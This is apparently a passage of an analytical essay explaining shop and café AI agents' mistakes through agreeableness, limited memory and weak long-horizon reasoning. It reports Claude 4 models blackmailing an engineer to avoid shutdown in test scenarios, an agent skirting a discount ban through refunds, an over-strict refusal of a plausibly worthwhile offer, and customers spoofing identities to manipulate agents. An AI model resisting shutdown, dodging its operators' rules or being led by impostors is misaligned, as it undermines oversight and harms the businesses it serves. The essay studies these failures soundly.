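**Dropping a decision.** Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them pointed out that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", and Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion it announced that it would simplify its prices and end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

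Agreeableness could explain both why Claudius announced an end to the discounts and why it brought them back. An agreeable agent would agree with the employee who criticised the discounts and then with the next customer who wanted one, so the announcement is not clear evidence of good judgment. Claudius could also have brought the discounts back because it lost track of its decision. It had a notebook, but Anthropic's account does not record whether the decision was in it or whether Claudius looked, so we cannot tell whether agreeableness or forgetting was the cause.

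A general urge to please does not easily explain some of what Claudius did that month. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, though doing so would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. Another customer told it that charging $3 for Coke Zero was foolish when employees could get the same drink free from a fridge beside the shop, but Claudius kept selling it. It also refused requests for dangerous items. A tendency to comply may still explain the discounts, but it cannot explain every mistake in the shop.

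### A manager built from the same model

For phase two, Anthropic added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, hoping it would put some pressure on Claudius. Seymour Cash set sales targets and required its approval for all financial decisions. In one message, it banned any price with a margin below 50%.

The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away by half. Cash also turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that these gave up revenue entirely, whereas a discount gives up only part of it.

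After a rule forbade discounts, Claudius seems to have shifted much of its generosity to forms that were still allowed, such as refunds. One would expect this if it was disposed to give people what they want. If it had given discounts only because it did not know they were bad for business, the rule should have solved the problem. However, the shop was expanding during this phase, and more orders can go wrong in a busier shop, so some of the extra refunds may have been deserved.

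Cash had the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots. It also dealt with customers mostly through Claudius, which was itself asking for leniency. A supervisor like this adds a second opinion from a source with the same habits. Andon Labs gives an example from a deployment in which one agent managed others. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the operations agent promised to start immediately and predicted more than $500 a month at "zero risk", and the chief executive agent replied that this would transform the empire. In the podcast Latent Space's *Reality*, Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, also discuss why groups of agents can drift back into "helpful assistant" behaviour.

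Anthropic has described the cause cautiously. In its first account, from June 2025, it "speculated" that training as a helpful assistant made Claude far too willing to grant requests. In December it wrote "we suspect" that many of the problems came from this training, and compared the agents' outlook to that of a friend who just wants to be nice. The firmer wording followed several more months of watching the agents, but Anthropic did not test a model with less of this training in the same shop in either phase.

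### The café that said yes and the café that said no

GPT-5.5, which replaced Mona's first model, made the opposite kind of mistake. When an influencer came into the café and offered to advertise it to 17,000 followers in return for something free, GPT-5.5 refused. Petersson thought the offer looked like a worthwhile investment, and guessed that OpenAI had trained the model heavily to resist manipulation.

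The two requests carried about the same risk, since a 99% discount on one order and a free coffee each cost the café roughly the price of a drink. The first customer offered nothing in return and relied on a promise that nobody had confirmed, while the influencer offered publicity and had an account the agent could have looked up before deciding. Nobody knows whether the publicity would have brought in any customers, so the refusal may have cost the café nothing. Even so, refusing every unusual request shows no better commercial judgment than granting them all.

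The staff also noticed a change. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista recalls that Mona was at first flexible about everything and did not push. Later, Mona counted supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. This stricter manner had not fixed the ordering. When the reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, there were none because Mona had not ordered any.

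This contrast shows that agreeableness varies between language models, probably with how their developers trained them, although the café's situation also changed between the two. It also suggests that agreeableness accounts for only some of the café's mistakes, since no customer or barista had pressed Mona to buy 120 eggs.

Repeated trials show more clearly how much models differ. Andon Labs also runs internet radio stations where models choose what to broadcast. In June 2026 a listener asked the Gemini station for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, and the station played it. The company then copied the station's history into a simulation and gave four models the same request 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time.

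In some of these trials, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's troubling historical associations and the need to be very careful, but Gemini still played it. The reasoning included the relevant facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain the choice. But this was one request at one station, and how readily a model plays an offensive song may not predict how readily it gives discounts.

### Whether habits from chat carry over to agents

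The helpfulness explanation assumes that models carry habits learned in conversation into work with tools. Anthropic's research on another kind of behaviour suggests that whether they do depends on what the conversations taught. In invented scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in training. Nearly all the training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had consisted of chat without tools. That worked well enough for models used mainly for chat, but it did not reliably govern the model's behaviour as an agent.

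Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar scenarios reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and a much larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Although these contained no tools and the dilemma was the user's rather than the assistant's, they matched the best result with 3 million tokens of training text, compared with about 85 million for the large set of scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

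Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. Some chat training carried over very well and some poorly. Kutasov and colleagues think the better examples worked because they taught reasons as well as actions.

The team also tried selecting training examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used as a reward model at the time. This worked even worse than selecting examples in which the assistant had behaved well. The team believes the preference model, which resembled Claude itself, had a poor sense of proper behaviour in these scenarios, which suggests that a model used as a rater can pass on its own misjudgments to the model being trained.

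These results all concern blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, so they don't establish how far agreeableness carries over from chat to agent work. It would not have to carry over far to affect the shops' discounts, because customers messaged Claudius on Slack and it granted discounts in something close to an ordinary chat. Choosing how many napkins to order is much less like the responses that raters compare. If helpfulness training is an important cause, agents should make more of their generous mistakes while talking to people than while working alone. The discounts, the credits and the vote all fit that pattern.

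### Other explanations for the concessions

Perhaps the agents gave in because they could not check what people told them. This was plainly true in one case. Andon Labs' connection to Slack used to show its agents only a user's name, so even a careful agent could not have told an employee from someone with an identical profile. Some people copied an employee's profile and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Only the rule that a human must approve every purchase prevented the loss.

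But a careful agent would have questioned the price no matter who suggested it. And many of Claudius's concessions involved no claim at all, as when customers simply asked for a discount or appealed to its communist roots. In phase two, better tools gave Claudius the information to fix many of its prices. Anthropic reports that it also became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but that the same eagerness to please still made it an easy target for the others.

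Weak instructions are a more serious rival explanation. The published part of Claudius's instructions for phase one has nothing about discounts, haggling or how far to trust a customer. Landymore reports that Andon Labs told Mona to be friendly and easygoing as well as profitable, so a relaxed answer about a discount was partly what the company had requested. Anthropic also says better prompts helped to reduce Claudius's unwise discounts.

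In the simulated vending test, where the agent is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, models with similar training as assistants can be stingy. Petersson showed Claude Opus 4.6 promising a customer a $3.50 refund and then debating whether to send it, because "every dollar counts". The model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, but the example makes it hard to argue that helpfulness training forces an agent to give money away.

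However, Andon Labs lists giving discounts "while being explicitly instructed not to" as one of the agents' two common mistakes. It also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counteract the constant stream of requests. An agent that needs the same reminder every day is under some pressure to put requests ahead of profit, or is forgetting its goal.

The two explanations are also compatible. Instructions can never cover every situation, and a model falls back on its trained habits in the situations they leave out. Weak instructions explain why the agent relied on habit, but not why that habit was generosity. An agent told only to make a profit could just as well have overcharged everyone.

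The last rival explanation is that the customers were unusual. Andon Labs says people tried to fool or manipulate its agents several times a day at most of its sites. It welcomed these attempts as free safety testing but accepted that they made the trials less realistic. Anthropic's employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price and got Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. An ordinary office would have produced far fewer bad deals, so the losses don't show what employing an agent typically costs.

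However, the testers affect how often an agent meets pressure more than how it responds. Some of them used forged documents and false identities that might have deceived a human shopkeeper. Others only had to ask for a free tungsten cube, a request that a human shopkeeper would probably have refused.

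## Mistakes that come from limited memory

The AI agent Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a small café. In Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026), Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, said the ordering problems were likely due to a limited context window. Once an old order is out of the window, she said, the agent "completely forgets" it. Eagerness to please is an unlikely explanation for these orders, because no customer pressed Mona to place them.

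### How an agent remembers

A language model keeps no record of its own between steps, so an agent's working memory is the text still in its context window.

Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, running a café adds 10,000 tokens of messages, emails and search results a day, and the software drops the oldest text when the window is full. The window then covers 20 days, and an order from day 1 drops out during day 21. In practice the order would drop out sooner, because the agent's instructions take up space too. If they need 20,000 tokens, the window covers only 18 days.

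Now suppose the agent bought 2,000 napkins on day 1. On day 22 it goes through the supplies a café needs and finds no napkin order, delivery note or message about napkins in its text. Nothing in the text shows that anything is missing. As far as the agent can tell, the café has never bought napkins, so it orders 2,000. On day 43 it does the same again. The café now has 6,000 napkins, though each order looked to the agent like a first order of a sensible size.

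Compaction reduces this loss by replacing older text with a summary when the window is nearly full. The model that writes the summary (usually the agent's own) has to predict what will matter later. A summary that mentions an account with a napkin wholesaler, but not the 2,000 napkins in the cupboard, may even make it easier for the agent to order more. Later compactions also summarise the earlier summaries, so a detail has to be kept every time. If each round keeps a given detail 80% of the time, the chance that it remains after three rounds is 0.8³, or about 51%.

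An agent can also keep notes in a file or database outside the window, where they can stay indefinitely. A note helps only if the agent writes it, finds it when it matters and acts on it. Writing down the napkin order on day 1 takes some foresight, but looking for the note on day 22 is harder because nothing reminds the agent that it exists. Some scaffolds load the notes into the window automatically, which solves that problem but leaves less room for everything else.

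### Gloves, napkins and holidays

If forgetting caused the café's surplus, Mona would have placed several orders of ordinary size, each after the previous one had left the agent's context window. The published totals don't show whether it did. Three orders for 2,000 napkins would give the same total as one order for 6,000, but forgetting would explain only the repeated orders.

The timing leaves only a little room for forgetting. Willison (2026) quoted Andon Labs' list of odd purchases on 5 May, 17 days after the café opened. A window like the one in the example would still have held every order since opening day. But Mona was at work before the opening, since the café screen that tracks its money starts on 15 March, according to Nextgov/FCW. Mona's window may also have been much shorter than 20 days. Hanna Petersson gave neither the size of the window nor the dates of the orders, and she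 described her explanation as "likely".

Buying 6,000 napkins may have been reasonable at the time. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported that between 50 and 80 customers came each day in the early weeks. If each used two napkins, the supply would last between five and nine weeks. The order looks absurd only at the later rate of fewer than ten purchases on most days, when the napkins would last most of a year. Part of the mistake may therefore have been a poor forecast of demand, which is a gap in knowledge, not memory, though the glove order is harder to justify.

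Even if Mona had remembered the order perfectly, it would not have known how many napkins were left. It needed a stock count, which a barista could have provided in a minute. An agent that knows its memory is short has more reason than a human manager to ask before buying, so the failure to ask was again a failure of judgment.

Limited memory is an even weaker explanation for some of the other orders. The agent chose canned tomatoes deliberately, if oddly, because fresh ones were spoiling, and it ordered the eggs in the first week of inventory. It ordered bread daily, so the previous order should still have been in its context window each morning. Missing the bakery's deadline looks more like a failure to act at a particular hour, which a scheduled reminder might fix without a longer context window.

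The holiday requests fit the memory explanation better, though they drew less attention. A barista told AFP that Mona did not remember them. An agent with a limited context window is likely to lose a request for time off, because it arrives in a single message and doesn't matter until a particular date weeks later.

People also blame forgetting for other kinds of failure. After GPT-5.5 took over the café, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak beat Mona at chess, and Nextgov/FCW reports that the agent gave up after a few moves because it could not remember where the pieces were. A few chess moves take up little text, so they were probably still in the context window. More likely, the agent had the list of moves but could not work out the position from it. Mona also booked an event for 150 people and never told the staff. It may have lost track of the booking, or it may not have realized that the staff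 needed to know.

### The handbook Luna did not look up

At the San Francisco store, the missing information turned up again. Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring a worker who was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook's rules were that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna did not apply these rules. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass without comment, although the worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late.

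Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna found it when the company told it to do "a deep memory search". The scaffold had therefore kept the handbook Luna wrote, and Luna had failed to check whether it had a rule about lateness.

Reports differ on which model Luna was running on. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 and Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both had run the store at some point. Luna may well have written the handbook while running on one model and failed to consult it while running on another. Neither model could have learned the handbook in training, so a new model would depend entirely on the notes and history that the scaffold passed on.

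Luna's behaviour after the search supports the memory explanation, because each time Luna recovered part of the record, it changed its recommendation to fit the fuller record. With the handbook in view, Luna first recommended a formal warning, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports. The policy prescribes a formal warning for a first offence of this kind. An Andon Labs employee then told Luna that it had already issued warnings, and after more prompting Luna agreed to dismissal, the next step in the policy.

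This is less convincing because Andon Labs also asked Luna to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit", a question that hints at its answer. An agreeable agent might have taken the hint with or without a handbook. The company itself wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us", according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026).

A manager doesn't need a handbook to see that 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts is a problem. The lost policy explains why no formal warning followed the third late arrival, but not why Luna left 11 of them unrecorded. Leniency could explain that, but Luna was not always lenient. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that when the same worker announced another trip to the shops with nobody else minding the store, Luna told them to "STOP". Luna could be firm about something happening at that moment,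 but it did much worse with a pattern that built up over months, which it could see only by putting old records together.

Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with other models and said the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated. Because this kind of replay gives every model the same record, it can compare their judgment about the worker, but it can't show whether they would have remembered the handbook.

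### The test that seemed to clear memory

The company that offered the memory explanation for the café also published the best-known evidence against it. In the original Vending-Bench paper of February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson found no clear correlation between when agents broke down and when their context windows filled, and concluded that the breakdowns did not stem from memory limits.

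Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages. Most of the models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, but the scaffold showed them only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. To make up for this, it let them keep notes in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database they could search by meaning. The researchers ran each model five times and recorded the average day the 30,000-token window filled and the average day the model stopped selling anything.

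| Model | Day the window became full | Day sales stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It is based on only nine averages, so a single model can change it a lot, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it to about 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its row comes from a single run.

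A correlation of 0.81 would not prove that limited memory caused the failures either. Both columns count simulated days, and some models use far more messages per day than others. A model that uses more messages per day will fill its window on an earlier day, but it will also reach every other point in its work sooner, including the point where it goes wrong.

There is a more basic problem with using this test against Hanna Petersson's explanation. Backlund and Petersson were asking whether models do worse because their input keeps getting longer. If so, performance should decline while the window is filling up and stop declining once it is full. An agent that fails because it has lost old facts should fail only after the window is full, since it loses nothing before then. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted another 51 days. Backlund and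 Petersson treat this delay as evidence against a memory problem, but forgetting would also cause a delay.

The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence against forgetting. On average it stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its context window was full, so in a typical run it had not yet lost any information. The logs also suggest that forgetting was not the usual cause. Most often, an agent assumed that goods had arrived as soon as the expected date came, found nothing to put in the machine, and went off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered. The email with the delivery date was usually only a few days old and would still have been in the context window. But the paper also lists forgotten orders among the ways that runs went wrong, so forgetting did cause some failures.

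Backlund and Petersson also tested the size of the window directly, running GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history. The agents with more history did worse. If forgetting had been this model's main problem, a longer window should have helped. However, a longer window also gives the model more text to sort through, and the researchers note that performance generally falls as the input grows. Forgetting less may have helped the model, but not as much as the extra text hurt it. The test also covered only one small model, and results varied widely from run to run.

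Taking notes did not make up for a short context window. Agents with short windows used their note-taking tools about as much as those with long ones, although they needed them more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, and never reread any of it. The one human who took the test used the same scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which have to be looked up later.

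The experiment therefore shows that agents can break down even when everything they need is in their context window, so a longer window will not always prevent breakdowns. It does not show how many of the later failures happened because facts had dropped out of the window. To find out, a researcher would have to check, for each failure, whether the fact the agent needed was in the window at the time.

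### Newer models and better notes

Agents now keep working for much longer. In the 2025 test, every model stopped selling, on average, before its run ended. The leading models now trade profitably through the longer runs of Vending-Bench 2, which they could not do if they regularly lost track of their suppliers and stock.

The scores don't show whether the improvement came from longer context windows, better notes or better reasoning. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, says more generally that final results "reveal little about why agents succeed or fail". It cites newer tests that trace profits and losses to particular actions, which would help to distinguish a forgotten order from a badly judged one. It also cites tests of whether agents turn their experience into reusable skills.

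Learning from a mistake is harder than remembering an order, and good notes do not guarantee it. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a programmer's work with a version of Claude that saves lessons to files and rereads them at the start of every conversation. After each failure, it wrote a note telling itself not to repeat the mistake, and then repeated it. One bug happened five times. This is one developer's experience rather than a controlled test, but forgetting doesn't explain it, because the agent had both written the lesson and reread it. A note about a past mistake helps only if the agent recognises the next situation as the same kind. Otherwise the lesson goes unused, as the agent's knowledge of the onion law probably did in the shop.

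### Whether a forgotten fact is a knowledge gap

When Mona bought napkins for what may have been the third time, it may not have known that it had bought them before. If so, it could not have worked this out from the text in its context window. This would be a knowledge gap under the broad definition, which requires only that being told the fact would have helped.

Limited memory is still a different cause from missing knowledge, because it has a different remedy. An agent has to open the café to learn how many people want coffee at seven in the morning. Mona had placed the earlier orders itself, so it had already had that information. To keep it, Mona needed a longer context window, a better summary or a list of purchases that the scaffold always displayed. Developers can add all of these without teaching the agent anything new about cafés. The inventory system that Claudius received in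 phase two provided this kind of record for the cost of each item.

A forgotten order therefore gives little support to the argument that a misaligned AI would fail early because it lacked facts. It is evidence that today's agents struggle to retain what they have found out. Poor memory could also ruin a long plan, but only while agents still have this problem.

The two causes overlap somewhat. If the agent never recorded a fact, better storage can't recover it, and the agent has to check again, for instance by having someone count the napkins. Some facts also go out of date. A note from 1 May that the cupboard holds 2,000 napkins becomes wrong as soon as customers start using them, and an agent that trusts it in July may run out. For facts that change, an agent needs to remember when it last checked as well as what it found.

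## Mistakes that come from weak reasoning over long tasks

A reasoning failure is a mistake an agent makes even though the facts it needs are in its context window. For example, an agent can keep good notes and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

An agent's reasoning can fail in planning (choosing the steps and their order), in inference (drawing a conclusion from the facts), or in execution (carrying out a settled plan). Language models also often fail to act on their own conclusions.

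Suppose Mona has to feed 150 guests on Saturday, and each will eat two sandwiches. Mona plans badly if it schedules the bread delivery for Sunday. It makes a bad inference if it concludes that it needs 150 sandwiches. It executes badly if its plan contains six orders and it sends five. And it fails to act on its conclusion if it writes that it needs 300 sandwiches and then orders 100. The café agent made a bad inference when it defended its opening hours.

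A model can also make the same mistakes by giving a familiar response out of habit, even when it could have found the right answer by working through the problem.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right on 99.9% of steps has a 90.5% chance of completing 100 steps, but only a 13.5% chance of completing 2,000.

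Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a given chance of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99%, about 6,930. The last improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Small gains on short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is, which is the effect the paper's title refers to.

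The formula assumes that no mistake can be repaired, but most mistakes in a shop can be. An agent that orders too few crisps can order more tomorrow. If the agent with 99.9% accuracy catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of getting through 2,000 steps rises from 13.5% to about 82%. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes at least 3,000 messages. If one message in 1,000 contained a fatal mistake, only about 5% of runs would reach the end, so the leading models must either make very few serious mistakes or recover from most of them.

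It also assumes that each step is as reliable as the last, but one mistake can make others more likely. Suppose an agent normally errs once in 1,000 steps, but once in 50 after a mistake it hasn't repaired. Its first mistake comes after 1,000 steps on average, and if it doesn't repair that one, the next comes after only 50 more. An agent like this may work well for weeks and then make many mistakes in a single afternoon.

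The original Vending-Bench runs looked somewhat like that. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the results as varying widely from run to run, with no smooth decline. Variation alone does not refute the simple formula, since bad luck would also end some runs early and others late. The way the runs ended is better evidence against it, because one small slip led some agents to make further mistakes over hundreds of messages, while a few recovered.

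### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately by giving models both the plan and the knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first word was "chair", worth 12, and the second was "bread", worth −40, the correct totals were 12 and then −28.

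The team first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them reason before they answered. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Yet fewer than half the runs of even the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have fallen below half only after 69 turns.

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models they tried, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on the next turn. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Language models first learn to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation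 of a history full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring back to their old answers. Telling models to check their previous work was less reliable, because the checking used up the context window and introduced new mistakes.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. When the researchers gave models a whole list of words at once, those that had to answer immediately could handle no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the pⁿ formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps.

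Running a shop allows many correct next steps, unlike keeping a running total, which allows only one. The researchers also read failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since it is often unclear which step in a realistic run was the mistake.

A model can keep building on a wrong figure even in a simpler task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each one, with reasoning turned off. The model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its past answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the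 right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The inventory system in phase two of Project Vend gave Claudius a similar reminder of its costs.

Newer models still carry mistakes from one step into later ones. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, the most common error specific to long tasks was a step that was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result. Long-task errors as a whole, which include forgetting, made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's.

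The most recent evidence comes from *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write programs that simulate chains of physical events in a 3D world. On one set of tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their starting level as the chains grew to 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's scores declined least when it ran in another scaffold, Codex CLI, so the length of task an agent can handle depends partly on the software around the model.

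### Making the plan

Planning can fail before an agent acts. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models either to write a complete plan in advance or to choose the next one to three actions in a task already under way. GPT-5 was almost as good at writing complete plans (74.5% correct) as at choosing the next actions (77.4%). The older GPT-4o chose sensible next actions 57.6% of the time but wrote a sound complete plan only 19.5% of the time, so an agent like it can make a series of reasonable decisions without getting closer to finishing the task.

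When the researchers added tools that looked useful but were not, GPT-5's success rate fell by 22 points when it had to write a complete plan, compared with about 7 points when it had to choose the next action. In another test, they removed a tool that the task required. GPT-5 recognised that the task was impossible in 75% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 16%. Mona's order of eggs for a café without a stove also depended on missing equipment, though Mona did not have that information in front of it when it placed the order.

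Sun and colleagues tested how much a better plan helps by having a second model criticise an agent's plan, letting the agent revise it, and comparing the results of the two versions. On a set of customer service tasks, criticism raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that were correct from 43% to 83.5%, but the agent's average reward for carrying out the tasks rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Better planning helped, but most of what went wrong must have happened after the plan was made or depended on things no plan could settle in advance.

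*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well models choose between options in the middle of long projects. They did worst on the choices with the most distant consequences. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting changed its accuracy by −0.2 points. The model reasoned longest about the hardest choices, but the evidence that would decide them seems to have appeared only later in the work. Bad choices of this kind come from missing a fact that only a trial would reveal, though they look like weak planning.

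### Reaching the right answer and doing something else

Language models can appear to act against their own better judgment, as people sometimes do. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this with a simple gambling game. A model gets 50 presses to earn as much as it can from a row of buttons that pay different average rewards. If it always presses the button that has paid best so far, it may never discover a better one. A standard method scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons the player has seldom pressed. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

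The researchers told Gemma2 27B to write down this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the correct button in 87% of cases, but even then the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives a figure of 64%).

The model had just written the answer, so it could not have lacked it. A preference for whatever has worked before fits the results better, so this looks more like a habit than an inability to reason. Training can also change it. Smaller Gemma2 models explored more buttons after the researchers rewarded them for good results, although they still explored too little. The 27B model also came close to the standard method's results when the researchers made it try every button once at the start.

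Reasoning before acting reduces the problem in other settings. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognized that a task required an outside tool and whether they then used one. For a version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning, knowing but not acting was more common than the reverse by 42.6 percentage points. For the reasoning version, the difference was 2 points.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect inside a model. The small model gpt-oss-20b navigated a maze with the whole map in view. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The researchers estimated the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move according to that picture.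 The average loss was 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

The model's estimated picture of the maze became less precise during reasoning, so a clearer picture does not explain its better moves. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use the information it already had. However, Okcu and colleagues point out that their measurements cannot identify the cause of any single mistake.

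These are small models in toy settings, and running a business is harder. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) put Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 in charge of restocking an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. The agent saw only the symptoms of hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier. Every week it had to order stock and write down what it thought was happening. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15, and every sale lost to an empty shelf cost $20.

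The agents were good at diagnosis. All four models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Deb and Krishnan then compared each agent's costs with those of two automatic policies:

skill = (cost of simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of simple rule − cost of statistical policy)

The simple rule restocked to a fixed level each week, regardless of symptoms. The statistical policy used the same symptoms as the agent to calculate the cheapest response. The four models' average skill scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, and two were negative. Those two models read the symptoms well but would have saved money by ignoring them.

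Those two models ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Their records suggest they overreacted, paying more for protection than the losses would have cost. The models also often underreacted. When a port stayed congested for weeks while demand rose, each model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks it had correctly identified as bad, although some of those weeks were so bad that even a good response might have failed.

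The comparison somewhat favors the statistical policy, which had the exact probability that each problem would start or continue, while the agents had only a description in words. Some of the agents' shortfall may therefore come from not having these probabilities. But the simple rule didn't have them either, and it still beat two of the agents.

### Consistent and erratic mistakes

If an agent faced the same decision 30 times from the same starting point, it might make the same mistake every time or make different mistakes. Suppose a café needs 100 bread rolls a day. One agent always orders 150. Another orders 50 half the time and 150 the other half. Both are wrong by 50 rolls every day, but the second agent's average order is right.

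Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula to separate the two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The mean squared error is 2,500 in both cafés. It comes entirely from bias for the first agent and entirely from variance for the second. The researchers call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1.

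The researchers measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When the researchers divided the attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more erratic, with about the same accuracy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

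Setting a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and made most of the models slightly more consistent, so reasoning does not necessarily make models erratic. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model has gone wrong. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were rarely more consistent than those of the smaller ones, and tended to vary more.

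Averaging ten answers reduces variance to about a tenth of that of a single answer but leaves bias unchanged. An agent can use this method to settle on a price but not to email a supplier, because it can't average emails it has already sent.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they think the models had learned mostly the right goals for them. They worry that bias, or consistent error, would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. A shop agent that gives a discount to everyone who asks is making this kind of error.

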